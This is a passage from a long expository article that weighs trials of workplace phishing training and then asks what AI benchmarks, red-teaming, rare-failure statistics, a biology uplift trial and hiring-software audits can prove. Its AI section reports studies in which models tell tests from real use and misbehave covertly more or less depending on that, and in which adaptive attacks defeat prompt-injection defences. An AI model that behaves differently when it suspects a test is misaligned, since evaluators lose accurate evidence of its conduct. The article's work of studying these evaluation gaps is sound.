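Grant Ho said in the University of Chicago's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Common Types of Cybersecurity Training* that the insurance and regulatory requirements that make employers buy such courses were "probably not providing good value in their current form".

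### Most people closed the lesson

One reason for the small effect is that few employees read the embedded lessons that Proofpoint's platform showed them. They completed 24% of the lessons. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and between 37% and 51%, depending on the format, lasted no measurable time, although browsers that block tracking may account for some of these. Boredom with repeated lessons does not seem to explain the low completion rate, because employees completed 23% of their first lessons and 24% of later ones.

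The most encouraging result was that employees who had finished at least one question-and-answer exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than employees who had received an exercise and left it unfinished. But each additional fixed page of tips that an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing.

The hospital randomly assigned the exercises, but employees chose whether to finish them. People who answer every question in a lesson they could close may already be more careful with email. Ho and colleagues reply that careful people should also have been more likely to finish the fixed page, yet employees who finished it were no safer. This argument is reasonable, but an exercise takes more effort than scrolling to the bottom of a page, so finishing one may be a better sign of a careful person.

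The randomized comparison provides little evidence that the exercises help. The average failure rate was 12.0% in the two exercise groups and 12.1% in the two fixed-page groups. But so few people finished the exercises that even a real benefit to them would barely change the group average. An employer could find out whether the exercise helps by requiring it for a random half of the employees who fail a simulated phishing test.

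The hospital's contract with Proofpoint kept the researchers from publishing images or examples of its phishing emails and training material. They could show only a template of one page's layout, short descriptions of the emails, and the emails' titles in Proofpoint's library. Another Proofpoint customer could look up the emails, but outside readers, such as teachers or competitors, could not judge the quality of the lessons. Customers who accept such terms also make it harder for other buyers to learn from their experience.

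### Trials at other employers

Deanna Caputo and three colleagues published a randomised trial of embedded training in 2014. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, employees received three rounds of simulated phishing, and those who saw a fixed training page did not differ significantly from the control group. The trial had 1,359 participants, according to a table in Rozema and Davis's *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (2025). That is too few to detect an effect as small as the one found in San Diego with any confidence.

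The trial that Lain and colleagues ran from July 2019 to October 2020 was much larger. It covered more than 14,700 employees of a large company with businesses in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. The paper gives the number of participants as 14,773 in one place and 14,733 in others, and its total of 117,864 emails, eight per person, fits the lower number. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw a training page if they fell for an email, and the other half saw no training. A specialist firm designed the page, which included tips, a video and quizzes, but reading it was optional.

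The half with training clicked 3,593 times, on about 6.1% of the emails, and the half without clicked 3,087 times, on about 5.2%. In the trained half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. A gap this large would very rarely occur by chance.

It is not clear why training would make people click more. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants and received 151 complete answers. Of those who remembered the training page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have believed the page had stopped a real attack. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on answers from a small group who chose to reply.

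The same experiment tested a cheaper measure, a warning at the top of the email that it looked suspicious. People who saw no warnings clicked 3,964 times, while an equally large group who saw short warnings clicked 1,427 times, or 64% less often. More detailed warnings did not work significantly better than short ones. The result probably overstates how well warnings work, because the company put them only on its test emails, and staff may have learned to associate them with a test. A real filter would also flag some legitimate messages, and people might start to ignore its warnings.

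Three of the same researchers later tried to find out which part of embedded training has an effect. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, followed 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland who each received three fake emails over six weeks. An employee failed a test by entering login details, and a click alone did not count. Some of those who failed saw a training page at once. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, which warned that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A third group got both, and the control group heard nothing. Among people who failed at least once, the results were:

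| Response to a failure | People | Clicked on all three emails | Entered login details all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 15.0% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 12.6% | 0.7% |
| Warning from the IT department | 136 | 6.6% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 5.6% | 0.7% |

People who received only the warning clicked significantly less than people who received only the training page. Lain and colleagues concluded that training helps mainly by reminding people that phishing exists. Interviews with 25 employees were consistent with this. Almost none of those who had seen the training page had gone through it. The few who read it said they already knew the rules and had fallen for the emails because they were busy.

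But the conclusion rests on only ten people in the control group (7.9%) and one in the training group (0.7%). The warning was also a threat, sent in front of the employee's boss, so the experiment cannot show what a friendly reminder would do. If the benefit comes from reminders that wear off within weeks, that could explain why the 2019–2020 trial, with eight emails in 15 months, found no benefit, while the monthly emails in San Diego had a small effect. It would not explain why the trained employees in the earlier trial did worse.

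Rozema and Davis tested training given before a phishing email arrived instead of after someone fell for one. At a US financial technology firm, 6,023 employees watched videos and took a quiz, another 6,026 also did interactive exercises, and a control group of 462 received no training until the study ended. Within three months everyone received one simulated phishing email. Security staff had graded the emails with the Phish Scale, a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for rating how hard a phishing email is to spot.

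The failure rate was 7.0% for easy emails and 15.0% for hard ones. Training had no significant effect on clicking (p = 0.450). If training did nothing, differences at least as large as those in the study would occur by chance 45% of the time.

The "(Still) Does Not Work" in the paper's title is too strong. The control group had only 462 people because the firm needed most of its staff to complete their annual training for compliance reasons. At a failure rate of around 10%, a group that size has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points in either direction, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit of the size found in San Diego. The comparison between the two courses is more reliable, since each had about 6,000 people, and adding interactive exercises made no significant difference.

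### What ordinary company records cannot show

Most employers will never run a randomised trial, but many have years of records on who clicked and who then saw a lesson. These records are misleading because employees get the training only if they click.

If a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 click on half of all test emails and 900 click on one in twenty, and training has no effect, then 95 people click on the first test, 50 from the careless group and 45 from the careful one. All 95 see a lesson. On the second test, about 27 of them click again, or 29%, compared with about 68 of the 905 who had no lesson, or 7.5%. Although the lesson changed nobody's behavior, the trained employees look almost four times as risky as the others. A vendor could also use the same records to announce that 71% of trained employees did not repeat their mistake.

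Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied this problem with 192,840 records from a large research university, covering 19,341 staff and 17 phishing campaigns between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one test email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who had not. The researchers then estimated how much of the gap the earlier click and its lesson had caused, using several standard methods:

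- With no correction for the differences between employees, a click and its lesson appeared to raise the chance of clicking next time by 11.6 percentage points.
- Comparing each person only with their own average gave a fall of 8.8 points, as if the training worked very well. This is a known statistical error. A click raises the person's average, so that their other results look low beside it.
- A model that allowed for lasting differences between employees gave a rise of 1.4 points.
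- Their preferred model, which also allowed for each person's changing history of clicks and reports, gave a rise of 7.1 points.

An analyst could therefore use the same records to argue for a large benefit or a large harm. Hydari and colleagues think the true figure is between 1.4 and 7.1 points, and that most repeated clicking reflects differences between employees. Siadati and colleagues had earlier concluded that the training seemed to help, but they also had to rely on a statistical model because nobody had assigned the training at random.

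Even the best of these models cannot separate the effect of making a mistake from the effect of the lesson, because everyone at the university who clicked saw the lesson. The records don't show what those people would have done if they had clicked and seen no lesson. San Diego's error page provided that comparison.

The study also suggests that a better page could prevent the increase. When the page appealed to emotion and urged people to report suspicious messages, an earlier click made almost no difference to the next test. But the university had not assigned these features at random, and it used the emotional pages only after emails that played on curiosity. The pages may have worked, or people may recover more easily from falling for that kind of email.

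### Why laboratory studies looked better

No large workplace trial has come close to the benefit that the comic strip appeared to have in the first Carnegie Mellon laboratory study.

Attention is probably the main reason. Ho and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which participants spent 15 minutes on training, while the typical hospital employee closed the page within seconds. Laboratory participants have set time aside and have no other work waiting. An employee whom Lain and colleagues interviewed described getting through a crowded inbox as "Next, next, next". Someone rushing through email like this can know all the warning signs and still not look for them.

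The measurements also differ. Many early studies of awareness courses gave people quizzes or asked them to sort real emails from fake ones, and the sorting task itself told them that some emails were fake. Researchers often tested people soon after the lesson, before they had time to forget it. Some groups were small and unlike a normal workforce. Two 2024 laboratory studies in Rozema and Davis's table had 96 and 117 participants, all university students.

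The laboratory results, which suggest that a lesson can help people who engage with it, may still be correct. The San Diego figures on completed exercises are consistent with them. But an employer pays for the lesson's effect on everyone who receives it, including the majority who close it.

### Replies from sellers and practitioners

In *Training Efficacy*, an undated post on its website, Proofpoint accepts much of the criticism. It says that recent large trials found "almost zero efficacy" for annual training and phishing programmes. It argues that this was predictable because people forget most of what they learn within a month and learn little from watching videos. It recommends interactive lessons within 24 hours of a failed test, but not at the moment of the click.

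The post misreports the San Diego results in a way that favours Proofpoint. It attributes the 1.7-point improvement to annual training, which at San Diego was KnowBe4's product. The figure is for embedded training, which the hospital had bought from Proofpoint. The post also attributes the 19% reduction to exercises based on the email that fooled the employee, but the researchers calculated it for both kinds of exercise together.

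Its explanations only partly fit the evidence. People who had finished the annual course within the past 30 days did no better than the rest, though they should have if forgetting were the main problem. Interactive exercises made no significant difference at the financial technology firm, where nearly everyone in the study had completed their assigned training. Lain and colleagues tested a delayed lesson, which arrived the next morning. It reduced failures compared with no response, but only about as much as an immediate lesson did.

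A rival seller, by contrast, welcomed the trial. In *Traditional phishing training doesn't work* (2025), Phished said that science had confirmed what the company had been saying for years, then promoted its own email protection product. The San Diego trial did not test that product, so its results are no evidence that customers should switch to it.

Other defenders, including Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), argue that training must be frequent and compulsory. Their evidence is a year of data from 20 companies in one European group. More than 1,300 employees received simulated phishing about once a month, and anyone who failed had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January 2024 to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter, close to the KnowBe4 figure of 4.1% that the researchers used as the industry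 average.

The study had no untrained group, and the failure rates of its 31 email templates ranged from zero to 36%, so the fall in its failure rate has the same possible explanations as the fall in KnowBe4's benchmark. The lowest monthly rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday.

Tóth and colleagues also say that employees who failed once and took the course were 70% less likely to fail again. But their data show only that about 70% of the people who failed once did not fail again. Each employee received about ten emails, and the overall failure rate was 5.1%. If everyone had the same 5.1% chance of failing on each email and learned nothing, 78% of those who failed would still have failed only once.

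New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but about a quarter of the failures. Training may explain why longer-serving staff did better, but so may a few months on the job, which would teach newcomers what a normal message from the personnel department looks like.

Direct evidence on compulsory training is limited. In the Swiss experiment, people who failed twice and then had to take a course did no better on the remaining test than similar people who were not required to take it. Very few people had failed twice, though, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

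A better objection is that clicking is the wrong thing to measure. If one employee reports a phishing email quickly, the security team can remove it from everyone else's inbox. The San Diego researchers did not study reporting, but Lain and colleagues did, after the company added a report button to its email program. About 10% of the reports on a simulated email arrived within five minutes and 30–40% within half an hour. In the last five months of the study, the reports would also have exposed 252 real phishing campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails. Automatic checks handled most of the reports, and staff examined about one and a half reports a day by hand.

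Reporting therefore looks like a useful defence, but it is less clear that training increases it. In a research poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), Rozema and Davis said that interactive training had raised reporting by 37% compared with a control group, in a sample of about 4,000 people. In their later paper, with 12,511 people, they found no significant effect on reporting (p = 0.417). For between 36% and 55% of the combinations of email and training group, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked on it, and training did not significantly improve that either. In Switzerland, promising people a box of chocolates for each correct report did not raise the number of reports. An employer who wants more reports may have more success with an easy reporting button and quick replies to people who use it.

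None of the three trials found a large benefit, although the hospital, the logistics and finance company and the financial technology firm had different staff and different training material. Each trial took place at a single employer, a limit that Ho and colleagues acknowledge, and a hospital with a different culture or a better course might get better results. At least two of the trials were long enough to detect the later gains that KnowBe4 reports, since the San Diego trial covered eight monthly rounds and the one that began in 2019 lasted 15 months.

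The evidence is even weaker for small businesses, because all of these employers were large. In a firm of twenty people, one bookkeeper may handle every payment, and an hour with a good teacher might help more there than a web page does in a hospital. None of these trials tested that kind of training.

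## What tests of AI systems can and cannot establish

Researchers could judge phishing training by comparing click counts between two groups of employees. A buyer of AI testing also needs to know whether the test measures what it is named for, whether the result holds when real people use the system, and whether someone will act on the result in a way that reduces harm. A medical chatbot might pass a "safety" test by answering exam questions correctly, then give dangerous advice to a patient who describes her symptoms badly. Even if the test did predict the dangerous advice, the hospital might launch the chatbot anyway.

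### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

A benchmark is an evaluation that gives every model the same tasks so that people can compare the scores. A benchmark for "reasoning" has construct validity if it measures reasoning.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models to see how well their creators had established this. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts read those that remained after screening. They found that:

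- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3% took all their questions from whatever data was easy to get, and another 27.0% took some of them that way.
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.
- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its creators intended.

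Contested definitions are a particular problem for safety. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. One benchmark might count how often a model helps with crimes, and another how often it insults people. A model could do well on one and badly on the other, and its developer could still truthfully advertise a high harmlessness score.

The choice of questions can also mislead. Mathematics exams taken without calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on one may not predict how well it handles awkward numbers. Public questions can end up in training data. On GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, scores dropped significantly when researchers used new questions of the same kind.

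The lack of statistics matters most when harmful answers are uncommon. Suppose a developer cuts a model's rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. On a benchmark of 400 questions, harmful answers would fall from about four to two, which could easily be luck. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that each model would have to answer about 3,700 questions for a test to detect the improvement 80% of the time. The largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur examined had 2,100.

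The review by Bean and colleagues covers conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that AI companies develop without formal peer review. The tests that assurance firms sell may be better or worse than those it covers. The reviewers also had to use their judgement, and two who read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately.

### Whether results hold in real use

A benchmark can measure the right thing but use prompts unlike those a system receives in practice. Kaur compared two popular sets of attack prompts with 9,089 messages that people had sent to real chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This isn't necessarily a fault, because criminals don't write like ordinary customers, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with.

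Many models can also tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means the model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session about 89% of the time. The newest models in the study from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

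Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, not whether models consider the question unprompted and behave differently as a result. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control simulated robots, provides some evidence on this. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made the model safer, because an obvious hazard may look more like a test and also be easier to handle. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation and that refusing might be right, but followed the operator's instruction.

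Experiments give stronger but mixed evidence. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, who found more covert misbehaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, and less when they added such reasoning. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites other experiments in which the effect differed in direction between models, or was small at most. A buyer can't correct a score for test recognition without knowing how large the effect is for that model.

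A test can also understate what a model can do if the testers fail to draw out its full ability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI help with novices who had only the internet, on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, yet the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Li and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind when a poorly chosen set of questions lowered a model's measured ability to recognise tests by up to 0.08. A low score on a risk evaluation may therefore mean either that the model is incapable or that the testers did not try hard enough.

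### Why red-teaming gives only a lower bound

Like the bank's filter tuned to 200 known attacks, many real defences fail against new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The papers that introduced most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

Later work found smaller gaps that would still worry a buyer. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks failed in about one episode in three once the attacker could adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate across defences rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model and by 11.5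 percentage points on another. Both papers propose new defences, so their authors benefit from showing that the old ones are weak. Even so, both found, as Nasr and colleagues did, that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones.

Red-teaming can therefore establish only that a system is at least as weak as the team found it to be. Let A be the set of all possible attacks, T the set of attacks the team tried, and s(a) the success rate of attack a. Since every attack in T is also in A:

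highest s(a) in T ≤ highest s(a) in A

A testing team reports the worst behavior it found, but a determined attacker may get closer to the worst the system can do. More time, more skill or better knowledge of the system can help the team find worse behavior, but the team still doesn't learn how much worse the system's behavior could get.

A list of successful attacks is solid evidence of weakness, but an empty list is harder to interpret because its value depends on the red team. Suppose a team gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system is unsafe, and the team finds nothing, the buyer should lower that estimate to 10%. If the team still gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe systems but also from 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because it counts trivial faults, finding nothing should lower the estimate only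 to 40%.

Kaur recommends trying a red team's method on a positive control, a system known to have the weakness the team is looking for. For example, a bank could plant a flaw in a copy of its chatbot and see whether the red-teaming firm finds it. Kaur says AI laboratories routinely build such systems, but almost none publish how often their testers succeed against them.

### What 300 clean trials prove

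A simple calculation shows how much a buyer can conclude from a test with no failures. Suppose a system fails in a proportion p of all uses, and a tester runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

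p ≈ 3/n

A tester who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who might conclude that a particular complication never happened because they had not yet seen it.

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. If people use the system a million times a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the test has not ruled out 10,000. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically contain hundreds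 to thousands of questions, while models in public use answer billions a day.

A 1% limit on the failure rate may be good enough if the failure is a wrong opening time. For this reason, Kaur argues that critics underrate benchmarks. If a harm occurs in one answer in 100, a test needs only 299 questions for a 95% chance of revealing it, and seven of the eight benchmarks were at least that large. But if it occurs in one answer in 1,000, a model has a 59% chance of completing a 520-question benchmark without a failure. Where a harm may be too rare for any affordable test to detect, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

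Developers don't always publish the numbers needed for this calculation. In its report on the model Claude 2, Anthropic counted four prompts out of 328 that produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. A reader therefore can't work out how often a user would receive a harmful answer. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact number of harmful cases and an exact total.

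The rule of three also requires independent trials. Test writers often produce several versions of the same question, and a model that handles one version will probably handle the others. If the 300 questions come in groups of ten versions, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. The 300 trials are then equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 1.9%.

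Attackers depart further from the rule's assumption that future uses are random draws from the same pool as the trials. They try one variation after another until something works, then repeat it and perhaps post it online. Suppose only one phrasing in 100,000 defeats a chatbot's safeguards. Ordinary customers will almost never stumble on it, and 300 random trials will almost certainly miss it, but once somebody finds it, thousands of people can use it on the same day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates total failures by multiplying failure rates by the number of uses, and warns that this estimate does not model such behaviour.

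For the same reason, a red-teamer who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial, not 100. Kaur considers counting each message as a separate trial the most likely way for testers to exaggerate their evidence.

Adding a second safeguard does not automatically justify claiming a lower failure rate. A bank might test a filter and a chatbot separately, see no failures in 300 trials of each, and multiply the 1% upper limits on their failure rates to get 0.01%. That calculation is valid only if the two fail independently, and one attack may fool both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) points out that, without any assumption about how the failures are related, testing the parts of such a system proves no more than testing the whole.

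Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, estimated the probability that each test question would produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so. This gives more information than recording only whether an answer was harmful. They took the ten highest probabilities, measured how these rose with the number of questions, and extended the trend. Using up to 1,000 questions, they forecast the risk from the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000. In experiments on Anthropic's own models, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method improves on counting failures, but it works only if future questions resemble the test questions, so it does not cover attackers who adapt.

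### A randomised trial of AI help in a laboratory

Benchmarks show that AI models have extensive knowledge of biology, and governments and developers worry that the models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. The benchmarks don't measure whether a beginner can use that knowledge to do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with a control group, as the San Diego researchers had done for phishing training.

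The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had first received four hours of training in using AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

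The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group, who worked without AI (6.6%), did. Chance could easily explain that difference. The largest advantage for AI was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a gap just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Since most beginners succeeded without AI, the 68.8% might have been mistaken for alarming evidence of what AI lets beginners do if the study had not included the internet group.

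The trial is reasonable evidence against AI having a very large effect, but weak evidence against a moderate one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

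In Zhang's study, by contrast, AI made novices about four times as accurate on problems at a computer. The two studies had different participants and tasks, so laboratory work may not account for the whole gap. But the comparison suggests that a good score on a computer-based test can exaggerate how much a model helps in the laboratory, where both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

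The main limitation of the result is now the age of the models tested. Participants used systems available in the summer of 2025, with safety filters off, and much more capable models have come out since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. A government deciding whether to allow the release of a new model in December 2026 could reuse the trial's design but could not rely on its results.

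The trial also had funders with an interest in the outcome. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, another funder, each had one representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Advance registration and blind assessment, which KnowBe4's benchmark lacks, reduced the opportunity for influence.

### What studies of assurance have measured

Hong and colleagues studied the effect of AI on people. To learn whether assurance reduces harm, researchers would have to vary the assurance. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tested an assurance toolkit in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, but they did not measure whether it reduces harm.

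The toolkit contains interview questions for everyone from senior managers to users, a chart of who is responsible for what, a scale that grades practices from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and a template for the final report. Kim and colleagues of Carnegie Mellon University tried it on a private firm's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They interviewed 11 people involved with the two systems. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions.

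They recorded whether people considered the toolkit necessary, complete, usable and likely to be effective, and which problems the interviews revealed. Some were serious. The firm had built its document tool under pressure from managers who wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, with little evidence that the tool was feasible. At the public agency, an employee who used the housing tool wanted information about its effect on people but could not get any.

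These findings suggest that structured interviews can reveal problems that a benchmark would miss. But the firm had already shut down its document tool, so the assessment came too late to prevent anything. Kim and colleagues collected no data on how well either system performed, so they could not check whether systems with better grades worked better. Like the Carnegie Mellon researchers who studied embedded training, they tested their own invention. PwC, a large accounting firm, sponsored the centre that funded part of the work.

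Kim and colleagues write that a true test of effectiveness would be a randomised study that followed organisations over time, and they treat their own evidence as exploratory. They cite an earlier review in which about two thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective. One of their experts could not imagine any organisation he or she had worked with submitting to outside assurance, and such reluctance would make it difficult to recruit organisations for a trial.

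None of these studies compared how much harm similar systems caused with and without assurance. A trial could do this by offering free assurance to a random half of the companies about to launch a customer chatbot, then counting incidents in both groups for a year. If 2% of chatbots would otherwise have a serious incident, and assurance halved that, the trial would need about 2,300 companies in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If assurance cut a more common harm, such as a batch of wrong refunds, from 20% of companies to 10%, about 200 companies in each group would be enough.

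### How testing AI differs from testing staff

For harms that are common enough to count, AI should be easier to test than employees. Employees differ, so the San Diego researchers needed thousands of people in each group to average out the differences. A developer can copy a chatbot, add a safeguard to one copy and send both copies the same requests. If the developer resets the copies after each request, earlier tests can't affect later ones, whereas employees can learn from a fake email and warn their colleagues about it.

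Tests of AI systems can also be repeated quickly. To detect a difference as small as San Diego's 1.7 percentage points, a tester would need to send about 6,000 independent requests to each copy, which software can do in hours, whereas the hospital's experiment took eight monthly rounds. Repetition reveals failures that a single attempt would miss. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), researchers sent the same prompts many times and found failure rates that looked close to zero after a few attempts but rose with further attempts before settling.

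Random assignment is also easier with AI systems. A company can send a random half of its customers to a chatbot with the new safeguard and compare complaints between the two halves. It shouldn't withhold a fix for a flaw that could seriously hurt someone, but many fixes are for smaller faults. The safeguard also reaches every conversation in its half, whereas San Diego's staff left about three quarters of their phishing lessons unfinished.

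Testing one model 10,000 times provides information only about that model. A trial with thousands of employees includes both careful and careless people, so its result should apply reasonably well to similar workplaces. But copies of a chatbot all share the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one customer's copy may work on every other customer's the same day.

Severe harms are harder to study than clicks because testers cannot wait for enough disasters to study them directly. They have to use a proxy, such as whether a model gives dangerous information when asked, and then argue that the proxy is related to the disaster. The biology trial showed how uncertain that link can be.

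AI systems also change faster than people do. A developer updates the model, a customer rewrites its instructions, or users find new uses for it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. After a change that might affect safety, 300 clean trials of the old version do not support a limit of 1% for the new one. A tester can rerun an automated benchmark overnight, but Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in a laboratory and published their results almost six months after the last session. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change.

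## Certificates and audits checked against the facts

A company that buys a chatbot will rarely rerun the tests behind it and is more likely to rely on a certificate or an audit report. Outsiders have occasionally checked such documents against the facts. Of the three cases here, the closest to AI assurance concerns a New York City law on hiring software. The other two concern a privacy seal for websites and a security report for software companies, which offer similar reassurance in neighbouring markets.

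### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an automated employment decision tool must hire an independent auditor every year, publish the results on its website and tell applicants about the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

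The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. If the software passes 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 45% ÷ 60% = 0.75. For software that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The New York law sets no minimum. An employer whose software passes women at half the rate of men has met its audit duty once it posts the figures, although it may still be breaking other discrimination laws.

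Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's decision. Two employers could buy the same program for scoring applicants. If one gives the score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, and the other does the reverse, only the first needs an audit. An applicant has no way of knowing how either employer weighs the score.

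In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings and contacted the employers. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. Twenty-six employers replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them.

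The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, some may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, and some may have paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Most of the employers studied hire Cornell graduates, so the rate could differ among other employers in the city.

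Some evidence also suggests that employers chose which audits to publish. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market violate that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with two low ratios before the study began, and did not answer when the researchers asked about it. Employers have a clear motive to withhold low ratios, because publishing them could help someone sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues say their data are consistent with selective publication but cannot prove it.

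A larger collection shows that employers do publish some unflattering results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of the 116 they found, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier study less than it seems to, because a full audit can have 23 ratios (for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and the 14 combinations), and one low ratio is enough to put it in the 53%.

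### What the audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues found more serious problems in how auditors produced the numbers. The law allows invented "test data" when there is too little real data, and 16% of the audit reports used it. Some auditors had created applicants' scores with a random number function. If the same function produces everybody's score, about half of each group will land above the median and every impact ratio will be close to 1, whether the tool is fair or heavily biased.

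Audits based on real applicants had a different weakness, since 83% of all the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The researchers calculated how much this could matter. For any group, the true selection rate must lie between two limits:

selected ÷ (applied + missing) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (applied + missing)

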